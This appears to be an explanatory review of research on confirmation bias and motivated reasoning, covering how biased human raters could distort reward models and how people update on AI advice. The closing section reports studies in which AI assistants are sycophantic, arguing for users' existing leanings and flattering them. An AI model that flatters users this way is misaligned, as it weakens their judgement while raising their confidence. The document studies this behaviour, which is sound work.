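An invented example shows how unequal scrutiny affects marks. Two AI answers each contain one equally serious flaw, and each time a rater checks an answer, she has a 30% chance of noticing its flaw. She gives an answer 5 out of 10 if she finds the flaw and 8 if she doesn't. She makes one check of the answer she agrees with and up to five checks of the other, stopping if she finds the flaw.

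| | Answer she agrees with | Answer she disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 1 | Up to 5 |
| Chance that she finds the flaw | 30% | 83% |
| Average mark | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Mark it deserves | 5 | 5 |

If the rater has to choose between the two answers and tosses a coin when their marks are equal, she will choose the one she agrees with in 77% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives this answer a lead of about 1.2 points, even though it is no better than the other.

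This rater never invents a fault. Her mark for the answer she disagrees with is the more accurate one, because she stops looking for faults too soon when she agrees. She would give any flawless answer an 8, whichever side it took. A developer could therefore correct her bias by getting her to check answers she agrees with more carefully. That would be less effective with a rater who marks down opposing answers even when they contain no flaw.

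### Wanting a conclusion and believing it

The supporters of the death penalty in Lord and colleagues' experiment probably believed that it deters murder and also wanted this to be true. Their ratings can't show whether the belief or the wish made them harsher on the opposing study. Edwards and Smith left motives out of their model and called the role of motives an open question, but they found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias.

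In their 2016 election experiment, Tappin and colleagues separated what people wanted to be true from what they already believed, and the bias followed what people wanted. They suggest that some of the polarisation in earlier studies may therefore have come from conflicting wishes rather than prior beliefs.

Supporters of both candidates showed the bias when the researchers excluded the 192 people who had begun close to certainty. With those people included, the bias seemed to be confined to Trump's supporters. Many of Clinton's supporters were already almost certain that she would win, so good polls could hardly make them more confident. The same problem could mislead a developer comparing groups of raters, because people who are already certain can look unbiased.

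However, Tappin and colleagues measured how far people changed a forecast and did not ask them to judge the quality of the polls. Tappin told PsyPost that it was still unclear whether the two biases also diverge when people search for or evaluate information. So the experiment does not rule out confirmation bias in a rater who holds a mistaken belief about, say, the boiling point of a liquid and has no wish for it to be true.

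### Working quickly

Raters often work fast, and the stopping rule implies that a time limit should reduce the bias. If the rater in the example had time to check each answer only once, both answers would average 7.1 and she would choose each one half the time.

In *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, Kappes and Sharot (2018) tested whether the good-news effect needs deliberation, using the task in which people estimate their risk of misfortunes such as burglary. In one experiment, 49 people memorised a code such as fA72B6 before seeing each base rate, then typed in the code afterwards. In the comparison condition, they saw similar codes but ignored them. People moved their estimates 8.4 points when they had a code to remember and 10.2 when they didn't, so the distraction interfered with learning. But it did not significantly change the gap between updating on good news and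 on bad news, which averaged 2.8 points over the two conditions. Kappes and Sharot calculated that the data were about five times more probable if the distraction had no effect on the gap than if it had one.

In another experiment, 55 participants saw the base rate for either half a second or four seconds. Again, people learned less when they had only half a second, and the gap did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The bias was larger under time pressure when measured by the correlation between each person's errors and later changes, but Kappes and Sharot advise caution because their other results did not show this.

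They also gave 68 people the code later, just before those people entered their new estimates. This affected neither the overall amount of updating nor the bias. People had apparently made up their minds when they saw the figure, before anyone asked them for a new estimate.

Kappes and Sharot sorted trials by people's estimates of their own risk, so their results share that weakness of the life-events task. A false asymmetry could also persist even when people are distracted. If the asymmetry is real, though, people can discount bad news without first thinking of a reason to dismiss it.

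It is less certain that the same applies to judging an argument. A person can dismiss a percentage at a glance, but finding the weak step in a page of reasoning takes time. Kappes and Sharot accept that deliberation may play a role in other situations. A time limit might reduce the search for flaws without reducing a rater's immediate dislike of an answer, so developers can't assume that fast ratings are more or less biased than slow ones. Unequal scrutiny doesn't take long, since the students in Edwards and Smith's experiment took only about 12 seconds to read each argument.

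### Political news

News headlines are more like the factual claims in AI answers, and many experiments have asked people to rate the accuracy of headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay) combined 303 results from 67 publications, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It measured discernment, which is the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. It also measured scepticism bias, which is the amount by which people underrate true headlines minus the amount by which they overrate false ones. A positive scepticism bias means that people err towards disbelief.

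On average, people were good at telling true from false (a discernment of 1.12 standard deviations) and slightly too sceptical (a bias of 0.32). Pfänder and Altay compared political sides using the 31 samples in which participants had rated both headlines that favoured their own side and headlines that favoured the other. The scepticism bias was −0.20 when headlines suited participants' politics, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.78 higher when they suited the other side. Discernment differed by only 0.08, which was not significant.

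A person can be more sceptical of headlines from one side and still distinguish true from false equally well on both. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, she rates true headlines from her own side 0.7 on average and false ones 0.4, and rates those from the other side 0.6 and 0.3. The gap between true and false is 0.3 for both sides, but she rates the other side's headlines 0.1 lower whether they are true or false.

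If a reader rates every headline 0.1 lower, her scepticism bias rises by 0.2, because she underrates true headlines by 0.1 more and overrates false ones by 0.1 less. A difference of 0.78 therefore means rating each headline about 0.39 standard deviations lower, roughly a third of the average gap between true and false news. With a bias of that size, people would still usually rate a true headline from the other side above a false one from their own. The bias would matter most when two claims were of similar quality, as two answers from the same assistant often are.

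People marked down the other side's true and false headlines by similar amounts. This doesn't fit a stopping rule in which people find only real flaws, because closer scrutiny should then have exposed the false headlines more often than the true ones and so improved discernment. This may be because a headline contains little to examine, so readers have to judge it by how plausible it seems. A long answer with sources and reasoning gives a careful reader more chance to find real faults.

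Pfänder and Altay had no politically neutral headlines for comparison, so they could not measure directly how much people favour their own side and how much they penalise the other. Most of the false headlines came from fact-checking websites and may have been easy to spot. In three studies that collected fresh headlines automatically, people were less discerning and too credulous overall. This casts more doubt on the finding of general scepticism than on the comparison between political sides, where the same participants rated headlines favouring their own side and headlines favouring the other.

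### Low marks and changed minds

Someone who calls a study weak may still learn from it and move a little towards its conclusion.

In Lord and colleagues' experiment, supporters of the death penalty said after reading both studies that they had become more favourable to it, by an average of 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become more hostile to it, by 1.7. If people generally responded to evidence like this, an assistant that gave users a balanced account of a controversy would push their views further apart.

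Later research has mostly contradicted this finding. One problem is that Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, instead of asking for their views before and after. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarisation on capital punishment when people reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

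The experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read the same two studies, so researchers could not isolate the effect of either one from their answers. Guess and Coppock corrected this in three experiments by randomly varying the information people received. They tested for backlash, in which evidence pushes people away from the conclusion it supports.

*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives corrected results for a death-penalty experiment in which 686 people read two reports, each of which found a deterrent effect, found the opposite or was inconclusive. Each report against deterrence reduced supporters' approval of the death penalty by about 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. Each report in favour of deterrence raised opponents' approval by 0.07 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Opponents may therefore have ignored the contrary evidence when deciding whether they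 approved of the death penalty, but there is no sign that it made them more opposed.

People's views changed more on the factual question of whether the death penalty reduces crime. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by 0.50 points, while each report in favour raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.11. Among liberals, who were more inclined to doubt deterrence, each report in favour raised belief by 0.30 points and each report against lowered it by 0.18. In both groups, the evidence against what the group tended to believe had the larger estimated effect, perhaps because people had more room to move in that direction. Yet the 118 people who rated the opposing study so poorly in the replication had also taken part in this experiment.

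Guess and Coppock found no general backlash on two other subjects, the minimum wage and gun control. In the minimum-wage experiment, which had 1,169 participants, opponents of an increase moved 0.77 points towards supporting one on a seven-point scale after receiving the most information in favour. Supporters moved 0.48 points the other way after receiving the most information against. The gun-control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, surveyed shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Of those who saw no evidence, 69% supported stricter laws, compared with 62% of those who saw a chart linking strict laws to more gun deaths and injuries.

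Guess and Coppock found one hint of backlash. On a broader measure of attitudes to gun control, people who considered the issue unimportant became slightly more supportive after seeing evidence against it. The result was only weakly significant, and they note that it does not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. They also acknowledge that averages can conceal individuals who move against the evidence, so their experiments show that backlash is uncommon but don't rule it out.

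This is fairly reassuring about how AI answers affect users' beliefs, but less so about training, because a preference comparison doesn't record whether the rater later changed her mind. If she marks down an assistant's correction as poorly argued, the reward model learns from the low mark, even if she has since accepted that the correction was right.

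## When discounting disagreement is rational, and how to test for a motive

A rater who gives a correction a low mark may be protecting her opinion, but she may also have good grounds for the mark. Someone who doesn't know how reliable a source is can judge it by what she already knows, and so trust it less when it contradicts her. If a stranger tells her that Paris is the capital of Italy, for example, she has good reason to doubt the stranger's reliability instead of changing her mind about Italy.

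In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) studied advanced graduate students in the sciences and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with what they already believed. Among the students, the effect was larger in those with strong beliefs. Koehler's Bayesian analysis suggested that judging research this way may be defensible, although he also gave arguments against it.

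### A rater with no motive

Suppose a rater is 80% sure of a claim, C, and has no preference about whether it is true. An assistant then affirms or denies C. The rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning it is right about such claims 90% of the time, or useless, meaning it is right 50% of the time.

A good assistant will affirm C if C is true and the assistant is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if C is false and the assistant is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). She therefore expects a good assistant to affirm C 74% of the time, and a useless one to affirm it 50% of the time. As she thought the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

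chance that the assistant is good, if it affirms C = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%

chance that the assistant is good, if it denies C = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

If the rater's marks reflect how good she thinks the assistant is, she will give a higher mark to an assistant that affirms C. She has followed Bayes' rule exactly and wants only to rate the assistant correctly. But if C is false, she has given the higher mark to an assistant that was wrong.

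The gap depends on how sure she is to begin with.

| How sure she is of C | Chance that the assistant is good, if it affirms C | Chance that the assistant is good, if it denies C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

A rater with no opinion treats both verdicts alike. As she becomes more confident, the gap between how she treats agreement and disagreement widens, as it did among Koehler's students. Most of the widening comes from her treating disagreement more harshly.

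Suppose a rater who is 80% sure of C compares two answers, one affirming C and the other denying it, and each is independently as likely to be good as useless. The two verdicts cancel, so she remains 80% sure of C. The chance that the affirming answer is a good one is then 55%, against 26% for the denying answer, and she picks the first. If she is well calibrated, meaning that claims she is 80% sure of are true 80% of the time, she will pick the right answer in four out of five such comparisons. In the fifth, her choice will train the reward model to score a false answer above a true one. Collecting more ratings would help if different raters made different mistakes, but not if most of them shared the same one, such as the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

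*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models the news business using the same inference. Consumers in the model are unsure how good a news source is, and judge it to be better when its reports match what they expected. Firms that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their customers' existing beliefs, even though this can make both firms and consumers worse off. Firms slant less when consumers also receive independent evidence of the truth.

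### Where the rational case stops

A rater who has good reason to doubt a source must still give its message some weight. In the example, the assistant has a 70% chance of being right on average, so its verdict should shift her log-odds by log (0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in either direction. Her confidence should rise from 80% to 90% if it affirms C and fall to 63% if it denies C. Her updating is symmetric even though she gives the denial a lower mark, so a low mark for disagreement is not in itself evidence of asymmetric updating. Something similar may explain why Guess and Coppock's participants rated an opposing study poorly but generally moved towards the evidence.

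She would make an error if she used her prior belief twice. Suppose the assistant denies C, and she lowers her trust in it to 34%. If she then uses that lower trust to weigh the same denial, she gives the assistant only a 64% chance of being right, and her confidence in C falls to 70% when it should fall to 63%. If she makes the same mistake after an affirmation, her confidence rises to 92% when it should rise to 90%. Her weights in Bayes' rule are now about 1.2 for evidence that supports C and 0.7 for evidence against it. This is confirmation bias, and it can arise without a motive. She may apply her lower trust to what the assistant says next about another subject, but not to the denial that lowered it.

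The rational case is also weaker when a rater can inspect the quality of an answer directly. Edwards and Smith's students, for example, had no good reason to mark down arguments for conclusions they disagreed with, because whether a conclusion is true doesn't affect how well it follows from its premise. Similarly, a rater who has checked every step of a calculation has little reason to rely on what she expected the result to be. But if she couldn't follow some of the steps, an implausible result is a fair reason to suspect a mistake in one of them.

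### Why earlier experiments confound motive with belief

The same low mark can come from what the reader wants to be true or from an honest inference, and most experiments on political reasoning can't distinguish the two. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make this criticism of two standard designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In the first, outcome switching, researchers describe identical methods to everyone but vary whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the second, party cues, they present identical information but vary whether the reader's own side or the other side endorses it.

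Both designs change more than the reader's motive. A supporter of stricter gun laws who reads that such laws save lives wants the conclusion to be true, but she also finds it plausible. An endorsement from her own party may make her want to accept a claim, and may also make her think it is better informed. An experimenter can attribute a difference in ratings to political motivation only if the treatment affects ratings through motivation alone. Statisticians call this the excludability assumption, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that these designs often violate it.

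Lord and colleagues' death-penalty experiment used outcome switching, but the size of the gap in its ratings is not enough to separate motive from belief, because nobody knows how big a gap the participants' prior beliefs would justify.

One way to test for a motive is to find people who want one thing and expect another, as in the experiment on polls before the 2016 presidential election. But such people are rare on many subjects, because supporters of a party tend to believe claims that suit it.

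### Trust in a message that carries no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) introduced a test that works even when people believe what they want to believe. He asked participants factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them to guess the rate in 2016. He asked for a guess they considered equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs.

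Each participant then saw a message saying either that the true answer was greater than her guess or that it was less. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. She didn't know which, and had to state the chance that it came from True News.

A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from such a message. She believes there is a 50% chance that the answer is above her guess, in which case True News would send "greater than", and a 50% chance that it is below, in which case Fake News would send "greater than". The message is equally likely from either source, so its evidence strength is log 1, or zero. In effect, Thaler put every participant in the top row of the table above, however strong their views about crime.

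The method also excludes several errors that have nothing to do with wishes. Conservatism makes no difference here, and nor do different weights for good and bad news, because any weight multiplied by zero is still zero. A person who clings too firmly to her initial opinion of the sources will make the same mistake after both messages. Thaler therefore models a motive as an extra term:

new log-odds of True News = old log-odds + evidence strength + φ × (appeal of the message if true − appeal if false)

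Here φ measures how susceptible the person is to motivated reasoning, and it is zero for a Bayesian. When the evidence strength is zero, any difference in trust between the two messages should come from the last term.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. His main analysis covers 897 Americans who passed the attention checks and preferred one of the two main parties to the other. They answered questions on nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. For each topic, Thaler specified in advance which answer each party's supporters would prefer. Sometimes this was the less cheerful answer. For instance, he expected Republicans to prefer the answer that crime had got worse under Obama. The motive is the wish to see one's own side proved right. A rater who has defended an opinion may feel something closer to this than to the wish not to fall ill.

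Participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger for people with stronger party preferences. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted messages that suited their party 3.7 points more than neutral ones, and messages that didn't 4.8 points less, so both contributed to the gap. He repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

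Half the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, but this difference almost disappeared when Thaler controlled for how much they had trusted each message. So what they wanted to believe seems to have affected their beliefs about the facts mainly by changing how much they trusted the source.

On political questions, but not on neutral ones, participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6.0 points. Thaler suggests that people's wishes had already distorted their first guesses. If a Republican's guess for the 2016 murder rate was too high, that may be partly because he wanted the rate to be high. A message that the rate was even higher than his guess would then be both false and what he wanted to hear.

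### Other explanations for Thaler's result

The test assumes that participants' guesses are their true medians. Suppose that, on average, they privately believed there was a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess. A Bayesian who initially considered the two sources equally likely would then trust welcome messages nine percentage points more than unwelcome ones, even without a motive. This is a small error, and few people have practice at stating a median.

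Thaler checked several ways such an error might arise. Some participants may have given a mean, which differs from the median if their beliefs are lopsided. But the results were similar for guesses exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds that participants also gave. Others may have guessed badly on purpose to make the source easier to identify. But first-round guesses, made before anyone knew a question about the source would follow, were no better than later ones. Finally, random mistakes would not favour either party.

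The remaining possibility is that participants guessed hastily, then thought of more facts on their party's side when they saw the question again. Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about welcome messages, since they spent 14.6 seconds on those and 14.8 on the others. But similar times don't rule out this explanation, which only requires that second thoughts tend to favour their own side, whichever message prompts them. Thaler accepts that the psychology of this explanation overlaps with his own theory.

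Participants may also have misunderstood the sources. If they thought Fake News sent messages at random, the prediction for a Bayesian is unchanged. If they thought it was biased against their party, they could have rationally trusted welcome messages more. But they should then also have followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones they trusted equally, and they did not. Thaler says the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants had this misunderstanding.

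The equal times also suggest that a wish can affect trust without the unequal scrutiny that Edwards and Smith found. A one-line message contains nothing that people could search for flaws.

Thaler's experiment is the best evidence here that a wish can distort judgements of a source's honesty even when prior belief gives no reason to favour either side. The distortion is moderate. In the example of the rater with no motive, the gap would be nine points for someone slightly more than 60% sure of C and 26 points for someone 80% sure. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but honest prior beliefs could easily explain more of the preference for agreement than wishes do.

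### Paying people to prefer one conclusion

An experimenter can also create a motive instead of looking for one. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) did this by changing what a conclusion was worth while keeping the evidence fixed. In the experiment, 193 students saw evidence that could be read in two ways. Two carts, A and B, each held an Urn X and an Urn Y. A computer chose X or Y using stated odds, chose the cart by coin toss, and drew a ball. The students saw the ball's colour but not the cart, and stated the chance that the ball came from an Urn X.

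In one of the nine problems, X and Y were equally likely, and the urns held these proportions of purple balls:

| | Purple balls in Urn X | Purple balls in Urn Y | Chance of X after a purple ball from this cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 29% |

So a purple ball favours X if it came from Cart A and Y if it came from Cart B. A Bayesian weighs both possibilities and puts the probability of X at 49%. Some people instead pick the cart that better explains the ball and ignore the other. Purple balls are more common in Cart B (60% on average, against 47.5% in Cart A), so these people would say 29%. But if they want the answer to be X, a small bias may be enough to make Cart A seem the better explanation, and they would then say 74%.

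Each student did the problems under two payment schemes, in random order. One scheme paid the same for both urns, and the other paid about 13 cents more for X than for Y. Both also paid students for accuracy. Qiao used each student's answers under equal payment to classify them as a Bayesian, a "best-fit" updater who relied on one cart, or someone who ignored the ball.

| Students | Number | Rise in the stated chance of X when X paid more |
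|---|---|---|
| All | 193 | 1.7 points |
| Bayesian | 132 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Best-fit | 33 | 8.4 points |

The near-zero result for the Bayesian group fits Barron's finding that people update evenly when they have only money at stake. Most of the average effect came from the one-sixth of students who settled on a single reading of the evidence. A rater whom the assistant contradicts faces a similar choice, because either she or the assistant is mistaken. If she settles on one reading and stops considering the other, a mild preference could greatly change the rating she gives.

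The 8.4 points may be an overestimate. In seven of the nine problems, the best-fit rule gives a lower chance of X than the Bayesian rule. A student who happened to give low answers under equal payment was therefore more likely to be put in the best-fit group, and would probably have given higher answers the next time anyway. The classification also depends on assumptions about random error. When Qiao let the amount of error differ between groups, the best-fit group grew to 63 students and its effect fell to 4.9 points, though the difference between the groups remained significant. Qiao's theory also predicts a larger effect on best-fit students when the two carts explain the ball almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction but were not significant.

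The students' prior beliefs can't explain the average effect, because they were the same under both payment schemes. But the payments don't show how the wish worked. Qiao notes that a wish that inflates the starting odds of X would produce the same final answers as one that distorts the meaning of the ball. In the model, either wish adds a fixed amount to a Bayesian's log-odds in favour of X, whichever colour she sees. Experimenters who record only final beliefs could fail to distinguish this fixed shift from giving two unequal weights to evidence.

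People's wishes can also affect their opinion of a source without affecting what they believe about the subject it reports on. Qiao describes an experiment by Bolte and Fan (2024) in which participants judged flattering reports more likely than otherwise identical unflattering ones to represent independent information, but showed no significant asymmetry in what they came to believe about their own test scores. For training an assistant, the opinion of the source may matter more, because the reward model receives the rating.

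### Why the cause matters

If a rater marks down disagreement because she wants to be right, paying her for accuracy could weaken that motive by giving her a competing reason to judge fairly, but a small payment may not remove it. Thaler's participants could earn up to 100 points for identifying the source of each message, which improved their chance of a $10 bonus, and they still favoured their own side. However, someone who moved her answer from 50% to 54.5% to suit her politics would lose only about 0.2 of a point on average, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a larger incentive would do.

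Payment for accuracy gives the rater who honestly believes C no reason to answer differently. Under Thaler's scoring rule, she expects to earn the most by answering 60% after agreement and 34% after disagreement. The money would help only if it led her to check whether C was true. If she learned for certain that C was false, her ratings would reverse, to 17% for the assistant that affirmed C and 64% for the one that denied it. She needs evidence about C from somewhere other than the assistant, much like the consumers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

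Both causes may be present in the same person. If Thaler is right that people's errors partly reflect their past wishes, a rater may have reached her false belief through motivated reasoning years ago and now hold it sincerely. Rewarding her for accuracy today would not correct the belief, but she might still change her mind if she saw good evidence.

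## Whether people update asymmetrically on what an AI tells them

Most experiments described so far used evidence from polls, research reports or coloured balls. An AI assistant differs from these sources because users rarely know how often its answers are right, and they often reveal their own opinion before it answers. Several researchers have therefore recorded people's beliefs or decisions before and after an AI's answer.

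### Advice on a diagnosis

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis with a brief explanation, and participants chose and rated again. The researchers had written an explanation for every option in advance, so they could make the recommendation agree with a participant's first choice for half the patients and contradict it for the other half.

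| | The AI agreed | The AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the confidence ratings as evidence of confirmation bias. They argue that someone equally sensitive to agreeing and contradicting advice would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement.

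The average change of −0.09 is hard to interpret because it combines cases where the second rating refers to the participant's original diagnosis with cases where it refers to a new one. In the 176 cases where people kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

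A person with no bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose she thinks diagnosis A is 50% likely and B and C are 25% likely each. She also thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis. If it recommends A, her confidence in A should rise to 75% by Bayes' rule. If it recommends B, she should now consider A 33% likely, B 50% and C 17%, so she switches to B and reports 50% confidence, as before. Her reported confidence rises by 25 points when the AI agrees with her and stays the same when it disagrees, even though she updates correctly in both cases.

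People who kept their diagnosis lost much less confidence after contradiction than people gained after agreement. This seems to be better evidence, but it leaves out the people most affected by the contradiction, because they switched. Those who trusted the AI least were probably the most likely to keep their diagnosis, and they had the least reason to lose confidence. The average gain after agreement also includes people who trusted the AI a great deal.

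The extra time people took after the AI contradicted them resembles Edwards and Smith's finding that students spent longer reading opposing arguments. But the extra time is weak evidence of unequal scrutiny, because anyone needs more time to consider a new diagnosis than to repeat an earlier choice.

The patients in the experiment were fictional, so participants had little reason to hope for one diagnosis over another. Any bias would more probably come from what they already believed than from what they hoped. Whether the recommendation came in a human-like or a machine-like voice made no difference.

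### Little room to change

In the diagnosis experiment, people revised their choice far more often when the AI contradicted it than when the AI agreed with it. This does not refute confirmation bias, because people whose choice has just been confirmed have no reason to revise it. They can only become more confident, and if they were already confident, they have little room to do so.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured beliefs with a slider, which also records smaller changes. They showed 304 people 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely each factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with each opinion. They then read an AI's answer and could move the slider again. The slider could not be left at 50, so everyone had to take a side.

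| What participants did after reading the AI's answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed sides to agree with the AI | 21.0% |
| Already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed with the AI but became less sure | 9.0% |
| Did not move the slider | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

The AI opposed participants' initial view on about 37% of the factual claims and half of the opinions, or roughly 43% of all cases. When it opposed them, participants changed sides nearly half the time, much as they did in the diagnosis experiment.

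Much of the apparent backlash in the last row, which Guess and Coppock did not find with other kinds of evidence, came from participants misreading the AI's position. They misidentified which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases. When Wu and colleagues reclassified the cases by the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share who moved away from it fell to 12.2%. Participants also moved away more often when the answer included hedges such as "I'm not sure".

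When participants thought the AI agreed with them, they moved about 25 points less towards its position than when they thought it disagreed. As in Tappin and colleagues' election experiment, the limits of the slider could explain this even if people weighed both kinds of answer equally.

A hypothetical example shows that a biased person's beliefs can also shift more after an AI contradicts them than after it agrees. Suppose the AI is right nine times in ten, so its verdict has an evidence strength of log 9, or about 2.2. The table compares a Bayesian with a biased person who gives full weight to agreement but only 60% weight to contradiction.

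| Confidence before the AI's verdict | Either person, after agreement | Bayesian, after contradiction | Biased person, after contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Up 33 points | Down 46 points | Down 31 points |
| 80% | Up 17 points | Down 49 points | Down 28 points |
| 95% | Up 4 points | Down 27 points | Down 11 points |

If the biased person starts at 80% or 95%, she moves much further when the AI contradicts her than when it agrees, even though she discounts what it tells her. She moves slightly less only if she starts at 60%. A researcher who compared the movements in percentage points would usually conclude that she had no confirmation bias, or even the opposite bias.

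Converting the slider positions to log-odds would solve part of this problem for the factual claims, because those positions are probabilities. But the researcher would also need to know how strong each answer was as evidence, and participants had no information about the AI's accuracy. The answers also varied in persuasiveness. On average, people moved 15.6 points towards the AI's position when its tone was neutral, 13.2 when emphatic and 10.6 when hedged. Answers with more facts and sources made people change sides more often.

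Another difficulty is that the AI was always right about the factual claims, so it contradicted only participants who were mistaken and confirmed only those who were correct. These two groups probably differed in how much they knew. The researchers avoided this problem for opinions by having the AI support and oppose participants equally often. But agreeing 80% with an opinion is not the same as thinking it 80% likely to be true, so Bayes' rule gives no benchmark for those answers.

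### A sycophantic assistant that brought people closer together

In both experiments, each AI answer took one side. Real assistants often give arguments on both sides, though not always in equal numbers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how such conversations affect people's choices. They recruited 1,510 Americans and used 30 tasks from earlier research, most with real money at stake. For example, participants decided how much of $3 to give a stranger, divided money between savings and an investment fund, and predicted what a company would earn.

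Each participant did ten of the tasks. In each one, she read about a decision, said which way she was leaning, and then made her final choice straight away or after talking with an AI assistant for up to four minutes. Some conversations were with an ordinary assistant, and others were with one instructed to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons for it. The suggested opening message included her leaning, though she could edit the message before sending it.

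To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed the considerations on each side of every decision and had another AI model mark which ones the assistant had raised. This model's judgements correlated strongly with those of human research assistants on a sample of the conversations. The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. In all 30 tasks, it also agreed with participants more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

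The researchers then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Among those who had no conversation, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and people on both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The group without a conversation serves as a control because people may drift from a first leaning even if nobody advises them.

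The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). The gap widened noticeably in only one task, in which participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Effects were similar for moral and non-moral tasks, and for tasks with and without a correct answer.

#### Why more supporting arguments did not win

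Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the assistant told people things they had overlooked. Someone leaning one way has probably already thought of reasons to, so hearing them again gives her no new evidence. Suppose the assistant offers her eight equally strong arguments, five for her leaning and three against. If she had already thought of four of the five, she hears one new argument for her leaning and three new ones against it. Even if she gives the opposing arguments only half their proper weight, they outweigh the new supporting one by 1.5 to 1, and she moves away from her leaning.

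The experiment did not separate the effects of the arguments people heard, the arguments they already knew and the weight they gave to each, so the result is compatible with asymmetric updating.

Other results support the idea that people learned something useful. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more certain of their choices in both kinds of task. Extra thinking time is a less likely explanation, because the gap did not narrow more in tasks where people took longer to decide.

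In the version instructed to be more sycophantic, 77% of the arguments favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary assistant. This version reduced the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant. Its effect differed significantly from the ordinary assistant's, so sycophancy did affect people's choices. It weakened the moderating effect of the conversation but did not push people further apart than they would have been on their own. The more sycophantic version also raised participants' certainty more than the ordinary one did, while their accuracy seemed to improve less.

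Participants rated the more sycophantic version very slightly lower than the other, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. Both versions favoured the user's leaning, so these ratings do not show how people would rate a neutral assistant.

#### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary assistant to be sycophantic. But 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people's choices further apart. Only six researchers predicted both that the assistant would bring people's choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this.

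To compare the results fairly with the forecasts, the researchers adjusted three tasks that gave participants only two options, replacing each choice with a rating of how certain the participant was that one of the options was right. When there are only two options, anyone who changes her mind ends up on the other side, so even random changes tend to narrow the gap. After the adjustment, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations, so the two-option tasks probably contributed a good deal to the headline figure. The gap still moved in the opposite direction from the experts' forecasts.

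#### How far the result extends

The assistants in the experiment do not seem to have been less sycophantic than usual. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and about two thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. People who used AI at least weekly moved more towards the middle than people who used it less.

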